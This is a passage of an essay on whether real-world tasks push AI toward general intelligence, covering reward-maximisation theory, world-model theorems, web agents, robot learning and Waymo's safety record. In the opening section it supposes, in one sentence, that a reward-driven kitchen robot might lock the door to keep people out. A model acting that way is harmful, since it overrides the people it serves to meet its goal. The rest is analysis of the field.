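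As evidence, Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance local battles against the whole board. When researchers applied the same method to chess, the program learned chess skills instead. This supports the claim that an agent can learn the abilities its environment rewards. But AlphaZero didn't learn to talk, because talking doesn't help win at Go. Whether the kitchen robot would learn to talk depends on whether talking is the easiest way to get a clean kitchen, and locking the door to keep people out might work better.

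The paper drew several published replies:

- TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay by Herbert Roitblat, calls the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the kitchen example, since nobody had built the robot. It is less fair to the Go example.
- Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to expressing everything an agent should care about as a single number. They favor separate measures for separate objectives. For the kitchen robot, cleanliness and the children's safety would then be two scores, and a gain in one couldn't silently cancel a loss in the other.
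- Alexander (2021), in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, asks whether any environment rewards an agent for designing other learning agents. People can do this, so an AGI should be able to as well. It is hard to see how a clean kitchen would ever require it.
- *Reward is not enough* (2022) also takes up the kitchen robot, and suggests that a charitable reader might take the original paper as a deliberate provocation.

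Course slides from McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment, which seems about right. Its argument is also not specific to robots, since Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of its environment, allow the environment to be simulated, and mention that a future agent might learn to communicate by email.

### Intelligence as performance across all environments

Two formal results make it possible to be more precise about how environments and intelligence are related. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for any agent at all, including people, flies and chatbots. Their agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. Its intelligence, written Υ, is

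Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

The other term sets how much weight each environment gets. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

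Under this definition, Deep Blue has very low intelligence because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment but badly in nearly all others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher, because it can learn something in many environments.

The definition doesn't restrict an agent's sensors or actuators. It gives no extra credit for physical environments, and it gives realistic ones very little weight. If describing a particular kitchen takes a million bits more than describing a simple game, the kitchen's weight is smaller by a factor of 2^1,000,000, so failing there would barely lower an agent's score.

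A defender of the pressure argument could reply that the weights are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One could instead weight environments by how much time people spend in them, which would give a lot of weight to kitchens, but also to offices and websites.

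The score also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Their approximation runs agents in environments generated from random programs, and none of these environments involves a physical body.

### Agents that must contain a world model

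The second result concerns what an agent must have learned to succeed. "World model" has several meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and such a model need not capture every aspect of an environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state.

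The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The environment's probabilities must not change over time, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the complete state and not choose at random. For any goal made up of at most n successive subgoals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent's chance of success must be at least 90 percent of a perfect agent's.

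Given these conditions, someone who can only watch which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose a robot picks up a plastic cup, and the cup slips out of its grip 10 percent of the time. An experimenter gives it the goal of picking up the cup 100 times and correctly predicting whether it will drop the cup at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these predictions with its first action.

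If k is 2, a capable robot will choose "more than 2". If k is 30, it will choose "at most 30". The experimenter raises k one step at a time and notes where the robot's choice switches. A perfect robot will switch at 10, which shows that its policy contains the cup's slip rate of about 10 percent. The experimenter can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and state.

The estimate becomes more accurate as the goals get longer. If a grip holds 90 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 14 percentage points for a robot that can handle goals with 11 subgoals, 4.5 points for 101 subgoals, and 1.4 points for 1,001.

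Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its surroundings behave, even if nobody designed it to have a model. This is a problem for the strongest version of Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. They also prove that the requirement disappears if every goal concerns only the immediate result of the next action, so Allen, the robot that scurried away from approaching people, could do without a model.

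The theorem supports part of the pressure argument, since a robot that can carry out many long household tasks needs extensive knowledge of how a household works. But it applies equally to a software agent that carries out many long tasks on a computer. Richens and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, unrelated to the physical world. The method recovered a fairly accurate model of that environment even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

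A real kitchen fits the theorem's conditions poorly. The robot can't see inside a closed cupboard, and a smashed plate can't return to its earlier state, which is why the cup in the example is plastic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the complete state, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes cautions that in this version of the proof, an agent can achieve the goals by moving at random after its first action. It needs to know the probabilities and do some arithmetic, but it needs no skill at moving.

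A larger gap remains between a world model and general intelligence. The theorem is about many goals in one environment, so a robot could have an excellent model of kitchens and still know nothing about tax law.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that an agent needs a complete model of even one environment. They prove that an imperfect policy that looks only at the present state and never chooses at random can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 100% once goals become long enough. They argue that real agents are reliable only in some parts of their environment. An agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts that don't affect its task.

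The original bound is also weak for rare events. If something happens once in 1,000 tries and δ is again 0.1, an agent that handles goals with 101 subgoals could be off by almost 0.005 in its estimate of the probability, nearly five times the true value. To bring the guaranteed error below the probability itself, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 2,200 subgoals. A robot can therefore be good at fairly long tasks without having learned what to do about rare events.

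### How rare events add up

Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions meets with something new, such as a cupboard with a child lock or a cat asleep in the sink. If the robot handles a fraction h of these events and fails at the rest, its chance of completing N actions without failure is

(1 − 0.001 × (1 − h))^N

The table shows the results for 200 and 5,000 actions. If the robot takes one action every five seconds, these correspond to about 17 minutes and 7 hours of work.

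| Share of new events handled | 200 actions without failure | 5,000 actions without failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | under 1% |
| 90% | 98% | 61% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95% |

A robot that can't handle anything new will complete most 17-minute demonstrations without failing, but almost no working days. One that handles 90 percent of new events will still fail on about two days in five. To fail on only one day in 100, it would have to handle 99.8 percent of new events.

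The calculation wrongly treats new events as independent. A house with one strange appliance probably has others, so failures will cluster in certain homes and more of the remaining days will go smoothly. The calculation also ignores severity, counting a dropped sponge and a kitchen fire as one failure each.

How the robot gets from 0 to 90 percent matters more. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of new event, all equally common, and engineers write a special rule for each kind after it first occurs. A robot that takes 5,000 actions a day encounters about five new events daily, so it would need about 460 days to encounter 900 kinds. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need about half a day. The engineers would still have to write 900 rules, but the robots wouldn't need general intelligence.

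Special rules can handle the surprises a robot meets only if the list of surprises is finite and the same ones recur. If each surprise is new, no set of rules will ever be complete, and the robot must be able to work out what to do. Real homes probably produce both kinds. The argument that the physical world demands general intelligence therefore depends on what share of events never repeat, and on how much it matters if the robot gets those wrong.

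### How much reliability customers will pay for

Tens of millions of people have bought robot vacuum cleaners that get stuck under sofas and tangled in phone cables. They put up with this because freeing the machine takes a few seconds. The premise that customers pay only for reliability is therefore too strong.

How reliable a robot must be depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose a completed task is worth $1 to the customer. If a failure costs $10, the robot is worth using as long as it fails at fewer than about 9 percent of its tasks, ignoring the price of the robot. If a failure costs $10,000, it must fail at fewer than about 1 in 10,000. Robots therefore need to be much closer to perfectly reliable for nursing, building work and driving than for sweeping floors.

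Even where failures are expensive, a company has three ways to sell a reliable service without giving the machine general competence.

Simplifying a machine's surroundings can reduce the intelligence it needs. A dishwasher washes plates reliably because it is a sealed box with a rack and water jets, and it never has to find a plate or pick one up. The warehouse robots made by Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carry shelves by following markers on the floor, in an area that people normally stay out of. This approach works best where one company owns the whole site, because a robot maker can't redesign a customer's home or a city street.

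A company can restrict a robot's task by selling a machine that mows lawns or milks cows and promising nothing else. Each new task then needs its own development and often its own hardware. A single machine that does everything may eventually become cheaper than many specialized ones, which is the best commercial argument for general-purpose robots. But that may take a long time, since a specialized machine is usually faster and cheaper at its own job.

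A robot that meets something new can stop and call an operator, who solves the problem by teleoperation. If this happens once every 1,000 actions and each action takes five seconds, the robot calls about every 83 minutes. If each call takes two minutes, one operator can look after about 40 robots, or somewhat fewer in practice because some calls will overlap.

Using operators greatly reduces the pressure to make robots that can handle anything. At a wage of $20 an hour, the operator costs about 50 cents per robot per hour. A robot that handles 90 percent of new events itself cuts this to 5 cents, which gives the company a good reason to make its robots fairly competent. It has much less reason to go further, because a robot that never needed help would save only the remaining 5 cents.

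However, a robot can rely on help only if it recognizes that it needs help, which is difficult in a new situation, and if it can wait for that help. A robot can wait two minutes when it is stuck in front of a cupboard, but not when it is lifting a patient out of bed. Self-driving cars face both problems at high speed.

Companies can also combine all three. A hospital could widen its corridors, limit its robots to deliveries and keep an operator on call. The argument is strongest for work where none of these options is available, such as rescue in a collapsed building. The market for such work is much smaller than the market for robotics as a whole, and it might not pay for the research.

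### Open-ended work on computers

The premise about new situations also applies to software agents. An agent that handles a company's correspondence will meet vague instructions, angry customers, forms with missing fields and websites that changed overnight. It will also meet criminals who systematically invent new frauds to get past it.

The calculation about rare events is the same for mouse clicks and arm movements. An agent that fails at one in 1,000 actions will almost never complete 5,000 in a row. Lu and colleagues note that success in web tasks often depends on one critical step, such as logging in, choosing the correct version of a product or submitting the order.

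Software agents do have an advantage when something goes wrong. A developer can save the state of the computer, let the agent try, and restore the saved state if it fails. Suppose an agent has a 61 percent chance of completing a long task. If three copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 percent, though the developer needs a reliable checker to pick out the successful attempt. The real figure will be lower because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. Restoring the saved state also doesn't reverse every action, since an email can't be unsent and a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover.

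This advantage has two opposite effects on the pressure argument. Failures on a computer often do little harm, so customers may accept software that is less than fully competent. But agents can also practice with less risk, which should make it easier to build a competent one.

The same three workarounds exist for software. Companies can replace free-form letters with standard forms, limit a chatbot to questions about deliveries, or pass difficult cases to an employee. They have done all three for decades and still employ many people to do the remaining work. An agent that can do that work could reach far more customers than a robot, because each new copy needs only computing power.

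Physical work requires some abilities that office work doesn't, such as judging by touch whether a plate is about to slip. Office work also requires some that housework doesn't, including the ability to design learning agents, which bears directly on Alexander's question. People do this job at a computer, and employers pay them very well for it. Companies selling software agents to those employers would therefore have a commercial incentive to train the agents to do it, while companies selling kitchen robots would not.

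## 2016 to 2022: learning from scratch on computers and on robots

By 2016, deep reinforcement learning seemed to suit both software agents and robots. In this method, the policy is a neural network that usually starts with random parameters. By 2015, a program from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had come close to or beaten a professional games tester on 29 of 49 Atari video games. The program received only the screen images and the score, and trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play. Because the method could be applied to any game with a screen, it might also work on office software or on a robot with a camera.

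### A screen, a keyboard and a mouse

In December 2016 OpenAI released a platform for training software agents in this way. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) described the platform as a tool for measuring and training "an AI's general intelligence" on games, websites and other applications. An agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it could use any program that a person could. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, DeepMind Release Software Platforms To Train AI To Simulate Human Skills*, the platform launched with over 1,000 environments, including browser tasks and the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

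OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. It called such an agent "a major step towards general intelligence" (quoted in Dice's *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI*, 2016). OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the resulting algorithm "could then be applied to robotics". He was describing a plan to start with software and later apply the results to robots, among other uses.

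Universe included some small browser tasks from a related project, which *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described the following year. Most of these tasks took place on a web page 160 pixels square, with an instruction above it. The agent might have to click a particular button, pick a date or forward an email. For more realistic tasks, the researchers paid crowdworkers to write questions and demonstrate how to answer them on real websites. They saved the web traffic so that agents could practice on an offline copy, because live sites change and an agent pressing buttons at random on a real airline's site might buy something.

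Some agents in these experiments learned from human examples. Shi and colleagues used behavioral cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did at each screen, as well as reinforcement learning. Agents trained with these methods completed a range of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", according to The Decoder's later article *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

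### Why random practice fails on a booking form

The agents struggled mostly because they rarely received a reward. On a page 160 pixels square, a 40-by-20-pixel button covers one thirty-second of the area, so an agent that clicks at random will hit it within a few dozen attempts and can start learning from there.

Booking a flight takes many correct actions in a row. If it takes ten, and the agent has 20 options each time, random choices will succeed about once in ten trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. If 1,000 copies of the agent each make an attempt every ten seconds, the first success will take over 3,000 years on average. The real odds are worse, because real pages offer far more than 20 options. Just typing a six-letter city name by pressing random letter keys works about once in 309 million attempts.

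Until the first success, the agent learns nothing at all. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters in proportion to the average, over many attempts, of

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | o)

R is the reward for an attempt, and b is the average reward over recent attempts. The other term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The update therefore makes actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. If every attempt earns 0, R − b is always 0 and the parameters don't change, even if one attempt filled in nine fields correctly and another only clicked on the background.

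DeepMind's Atari program had the same problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and the program averaged a score of zero.

Developers can help by giving partial rewards, such as a tenth of a point for each correct field, but somebody then has to design a reward for each website, which is a lot of work for an agent meant to work on any website. Demonstrations can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) noted that one mistake can ruin an entire task, such as booking a flight or replying to an email. They used a few demonstrations to infer a rough outline, such as "click a text box, type something, click a button", and let the agent experiment only within that outline. If this cuts the options in the flight example from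 20 to 3 at each step, a random attempt succeeds about once in 59,000 tries, and the 1,000 copies need about ten minutes instead of 3,000 years.

The early agents also "struggled to generalize beyond the environments" in which they had practiced, according to *AgentStudio* (2024), a toolkit for building such agents. In early 2022 a DeepMind team reached the average human level on the small tasks, which involved actions like clicking buttons on toy web pages, but it needed 2.4 million demonstrations that took people about 6,300 hours to record.

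Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on World of Bits at OpenAI, thought the agents' main handicap was ignorance. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy* episode of October 2022, he recalled agents that began by mashing the keyboard and mouse and could succeed only by stumbling on a correct booking. They couldn't read and didn't know what a button or a booking was. People try few wrong buttons on an unfamiliar airline website because they already know these things. Karpathy thought the project had come too early, and that it was time to try again with a language model that had learned them in pretraining. In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used pretraining to build an agent that worked from pixels alone and beat crowdworkers on an extended version of the small tasks.

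### Google's grasping robots

Robots faced the opposite combination of problems. Their attempts were slow and expensive, but on some simple tasks even random attempts were often successful.

In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016), Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google set up between 6 and 14 robot arms, each above a bin of household objects. Over two months the arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick something up. Each robot labeled its own results by checking whether its gripper had closed on something and whether the picture of the bin had changed. At first the arms moved at random, but they still picked something up in roughly 10 to 30 percent of attempts, so the network had thousands of successes to learn from almost immediately.

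The network took a camera image and a possible movement of the gripper, and estimated the probability that the movement would lead to a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the software used the network to score 64 random candidates, kept the best six, generated new candidates similar to those, and repeated the process. The arm made the best movement found, and the software then chose again using a new picture. This let the robot correct its errors and follow an object that rolled away.

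On objects it had not seen in training, the system failed about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for a system with hand-designed rules. It also learned a different technique for soft objects without being programmed to do so. With a sponge, for example, it would push one finger into the middle and pinch.

A 2018 follow-up by Google researchers, QT-Opt, used 580,000 grasp attempts and succeeded on 96 percent of grasps of unfamiliar objects. It learned to push objects apart before picking one up, and to try again after dropping one. By then a robot could learn a reliable physical skill by trial and error. But it took seven robots four months to learn to pick objects out of a bin, and they didn't learn to put them in a particular place.

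### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI tried to avoid slow physical practice by training robots in simulation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how the company's robotics team got a humanlike hand to learn to turn the faces of the cube without dropping it. The hand was a commercial model with 24 joints that the team had used a year earlier to rotate a simple block.

A conventional program solved the puzzle by working out which faces to turn, and the neural network had to find the finger movements. Gary Marcus complained at the time that the publicity blurred this distinction. The complaint was reasonable, although the finger movements were the much harder part, since programs had been solving the puzzle for decades.

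Simulated practice is cheap, but no simulator reproduces a real hand exactly. The engineers couldn't measure the friction of every fingertip or the slack in every tendon, and a policy that relied on the simulator's values would fail on the real hand. Their solution was to vary the simulation so much that the real world would be, in effect, one more variation:

1. Training started in one simulated setting, with fixed values for the size of the cube, its weight, the friction, the strength of gravity and so on.
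2. The software regularly tested the policy at the edge of each value's allowed range. If the policy did well with the largest cube so far, for example, the software allowed slightly larger ones. If it did badly, the software narrowed the range again.
3. As the ranges grew, the policy could no longer succeed by memorizing one set of conditions. It had a memory of recent events, which it could use to adjust to the particular cube and hand it was dealing with.
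4. The team then ran the policy on the real hand, without any training there.

There is good evidence that the policy did adjust. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a simulated run, its next few moves took longer, and then it sped up again. The real hand also kept working, though less well, when they put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or nudged the cube with a toy giraffe.

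Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, which OpenAI's computers generated over several months. The best policy completed 60 percent of attempts on cubes that needed 15 face turns, and 20 percent on the hardest scrambles, which need 26. The team ran only ten trials, so 20 percent means two successes. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned, while cameras tracked the cube's position in the hand.

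These percentages imply that the hand completed each face turn about 94 to 97 percent of the time. To complete 99 percent of the hardest scrambles, it could fail on no more than about one turn in 2,600.

The experiment is a problem for the pressure argument. Handling a Rubik's Cube with one hand is difficult for many people, and mistakes had physical consequences. But the team managed it with a policy that could do nothing else, much as IBM had done with chess. The policy learned to cope with disturbances such as a glove and a toy giraffe by practicing a single task under more varied conditions. Opening a jar would have required a new simulation and more training.

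### OpenAI closes its robotics team

In July 2021 the technology site VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. A spokesperson said the company had decided to do so the previous October and had found other approaches that led to faster progress. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who had led the team, explained his reasons on a podcast run by the software company Weights & Biases.

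Zaremba said he disbanded the team mainly because robotics had too little data. The team had expected to go very far with reinforcement learning and data that the robots generated themselves, but he now thought that AI made enormous progress wherever data was plentiful. In his view, pretraining was about 100 times cheaper for making a model more intelligent. He gave no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a strong impression. He also said that the choice had been hard, that he still believed in robotics, and that he would have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company, but its aim was AGI.

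OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prefer language models, since it had begun selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Still, Zaremba had spent years working on robots, so he had more reason than most people to defend them. OpenAI returned to robotics after language models had changed how researchers train robots.

GPT-3 shows what he meant about data. OpenAI trained the model on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 225 billion words, mostly from web pages and books. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 1,700 years to get through them. OpenAI had to collect and filter this text, but people had already written it for their own purposes. Google's 14 arms, by comparison, could have gathered at most 2.3 years of experience in their two months, even if they had all run day and night. At that pace they would have made about five million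 grasps in a year, all from the same kind of bin.

Time alone doesn't explain the difference, though. The simulated hand had 13,000 years of practice, more than seven times as long as it would take to read GPT-3's training data, and it learned one skill. GPT-3 learned, imperfectly, to translate, summarize, answer questions and write simple programs, and it could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Its training text covered most of the subjects people write about, whereas every simulated year involved the same hand and much the same object. In another interview, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Wojciech Zaremba said that GPT had learned from "the experience of humanity" and not from that of a single human.

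When Universe came out, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, suggested in *Issue 19* of his newsletter that the new strategic battleground in AI would be environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark, 2016). He was right about computation, but GPT-3 learned from a static dataset, and OpenAI had stopped supporting Universe by 2018.

### Karpathy compares the two routes

When Karpathy spoke with Fridman in October 2022, he had worked on both routes. He helped found OpenAI and worked there on World of Bits, then spent five years directing AI at Tesla. Tesla had shown a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, about a month before the interview. Karpathy had left the company that summer but said he might return one day to work on the robot, so he was not a neutral judge.

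He saw the two projects as similar because people have designed software for someone with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, and buildings and tools for someone with a human body. An agent that can use the standard equipment in either setting can in principle do anything there, even if a specialized machine would do each task better. He also thought a general-purpose robot made economic sense, because designing a new robot and collecting new data for every task is so much work.

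When Fridman asked about AGI, Karpathy said he doubted that text was enough for a full understanding of the world, partly because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that things fall. He thought models also needed images and video. He saw it as a big open question whether they needed to touch things and run their own experiments too. He said Optimus was therefore "like a hedge in AGI", because it would be useful if data from the internet turned out not to be enough. Millions of humanoid robots could act in the world and deal with people, and if that didn't eventually lead to AGI, he wasn't sure what would.

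Karpathy said that Tesla's Optimus robot might lead to AGI if internet data was not enough. He said the robot route "takes longer, but it's much more certain". The internet route might also work, and it didn't require anyone to build machines and fit them into society. Lex Fridman Podcast listings show that the podcast later released a clip titled "Tesla Bot will lead to AGI", which leaves out Karpathy's condition.

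Karpathy's reasoning favors software agents to reach AGI first, because their route is faster if data from the internet is enough. Robots would come first only if that data isn't enough, so their chance of being first can't be higher than the chance that software needs something only a body can supply. Karpathy didn't put a number on that chance. Later in the conversation he said it was quite likely that people would be interacting with "digital entities", and he expected AGI to arrive gradually through products such as GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers.

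Karpathy's claim that the robot route is more certain is harder to defend. A robot has at least as much to learn from as a software agent, since it can use everything on the internet as well as physical experience. But the physical experience helps only if software agents fall short of general intelligence for lack of it. If they need a better way to learn or remember, a body won't supply it, and Optimus could stall for the same sort of reason that Cog did. Karpathy had just described how World of Bits failed even though its agents had the right interface and could practice without limit.

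## Self-driving cars from 2004 to 2026

Driving is the longest-running test of the pressure argument. Drivers face new situations every day, and mistakes can kill people. Marcus writes in *Rethinking “driverless cars”* that companies have spent over $100 billion on the problem. A car is also a cleaner test than a kitchen robot. It only has to steer, accelerate and brake, so its failures can't be due to poor dexterity.

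### "Real-world AI"

In July 2020 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a conference in Shanghai that he was confident Tesla would have the basic functionality for "level 5 autonomy" that year, according to The Next Web's *Why Elon Musk is wrong about Level 5 self-driving cars* (2020). The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 car can drive without a human driver only under set conditions, such as in a particular area or type of weather, while a Level 5 car can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

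Within a year Musk thought the problem was much bigger. In April 2021 he tweeted that "a major part of real-world AI has to be solved" before cars could drive themselves, because roads suit "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains and eyes, according to Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*. NDTV reported that he repeated the point on July 3, 2021, adding that "nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality", and admitted that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard.

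Musk didn't define "real-world AI" in these tweets. The term seems to mean less than AGI, since a car's software could interpret streets without being able to interpret contracts. The phrase also suited Tesla, which could use it to present a late product as progress on something larger.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong debated the stronger claim in *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*. One difficult case was a person who stands in front of a car to delay it, though a commenter doubted that people handle this especially well either. Another pointed out that a car only has to make the kind of decisions people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what an AGI would have to do.

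Brooks wrote on his blog that an AGI should be able to drive, but that a self-driving car doesn't need human-level general intelligence. Marcus reasoned that if driving is this hard, hopes of AGI soon are "likely wildly unrealistic". This argument holds only if AGI must include driving, or if driving is a fair guide to how hard other tasks are for machines. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

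### The DARPA races

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held three races for driverless vehicles.

| Race | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm got just over 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, one of them over the time limit | Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours 54 minutes |
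| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, averaging about 14 miles per hour |

DARPA gave the teams a list of GPS points to follow through the desert, but the vehicles had to find the drivable ground between them. Stanley's lasers could identify flat ground only a short distance ahead. Its software used those patches to learn what drivable ground looked like in images from the camera, which had a longer range. If the images showed similar ground farther ahead, Stanley could speed up.

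The 2007 race took place on a disused air base in California. The robots had to park, merge and take turns at four-way stops among cars with human drivers, but there were no pedestrians. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson from the Carnegie Mellon team. The project became the company Waymo in 2016.

### How a Waymo car works

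Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of microphones. A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Radar measures speed and copes well with rain and fog, while cameras can read signs and traffic lights. The software uses all of these to drive, in roughly four steps that it repeats many times a second:

1. The car finds its exact position by matching what it senses to a detailed map of lanes, curbs and traffic lights. Waymo makes this map before it opens in a city, using cars with human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).
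2. Neural networks identify vehicles, people and other objects, and estimate how fast each is moving.
3. The software predicts several paths that each of them might take and gives each path a probability. In a 2023 research system called MotionLM, Waymo did this much as a language model predicts text, with short movements in place of words.
4. The software compares possible paths for the car and chooses one that makes progress, obeys traffic rules and avoids the predicted paths of others.

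Suppose a van is blocking a self-driving car's lane and a cyclist is approaching from the other direction. The cyclist will probably keep going but might stop to let the car pass the van. The car waits and updates its prediction as the cyclist moves.

Waymo also trains and tests the software in simulation, where engineers can replay a real near miss but make a car go faster or turn later. Waymo and the British company Wayve use world models to generate outlandish situations for their cars to practice in. But Hindustan Times notes that world models struggle to simulate situations outside their training data.

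Waymo has turned to general-purpose AI to handle rare scenes. In December 2025 it described a component it had trained using Gemini, Google's language model, to draw on Gemini's broad knowledge of the world. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The road past it might be physically clear, but a car using general knowledge about fires would take another route.

If the software is still uncertain, the car can request help from a person. Waymo says its remote assistance agents give the car more information in difficult or uncommon situations. They might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car drives itself.

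Karpathy suspected that people did more than this. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that the companies had moved the driver out of sight rather than really removing them, though he admitted that he was guessing about Waymo. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, too many for one person to drive, so the cars must be doing nearly all of the driving.

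Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request to a remote human worker for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at the same time that some stood in intersections waiting for a response.

### Waymo's safety record

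Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. In September the service reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), with a fleet of over 4,000 vehicles (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*). That month Waymo provided about 1.53 million rides in California, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

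Waymo's own analysis compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most. It gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

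Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies with driverless cars to file. It counts crashes by human drivers using police records, which it adjusts to give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. It also adjusts for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32 percent of the total. Without this second adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent.

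The choice of neighborhoods for the human benchmark can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, calculated 1.27, but they used the whole urban area and made no allowance for unreported crashes. Dense streets have more crashes, so some adjustment is reasonable, but a city's result depends heavily on the method used.

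Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, so their study is a useful check on Waymo's figures. Driverless-car companies reported even scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. The cars' rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own result.

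Waymo's advantage varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where the figure is based on only two crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. This difference makes sense because a careful driver can do more to avoid hitting the car in front than to avoid being hit from behind.

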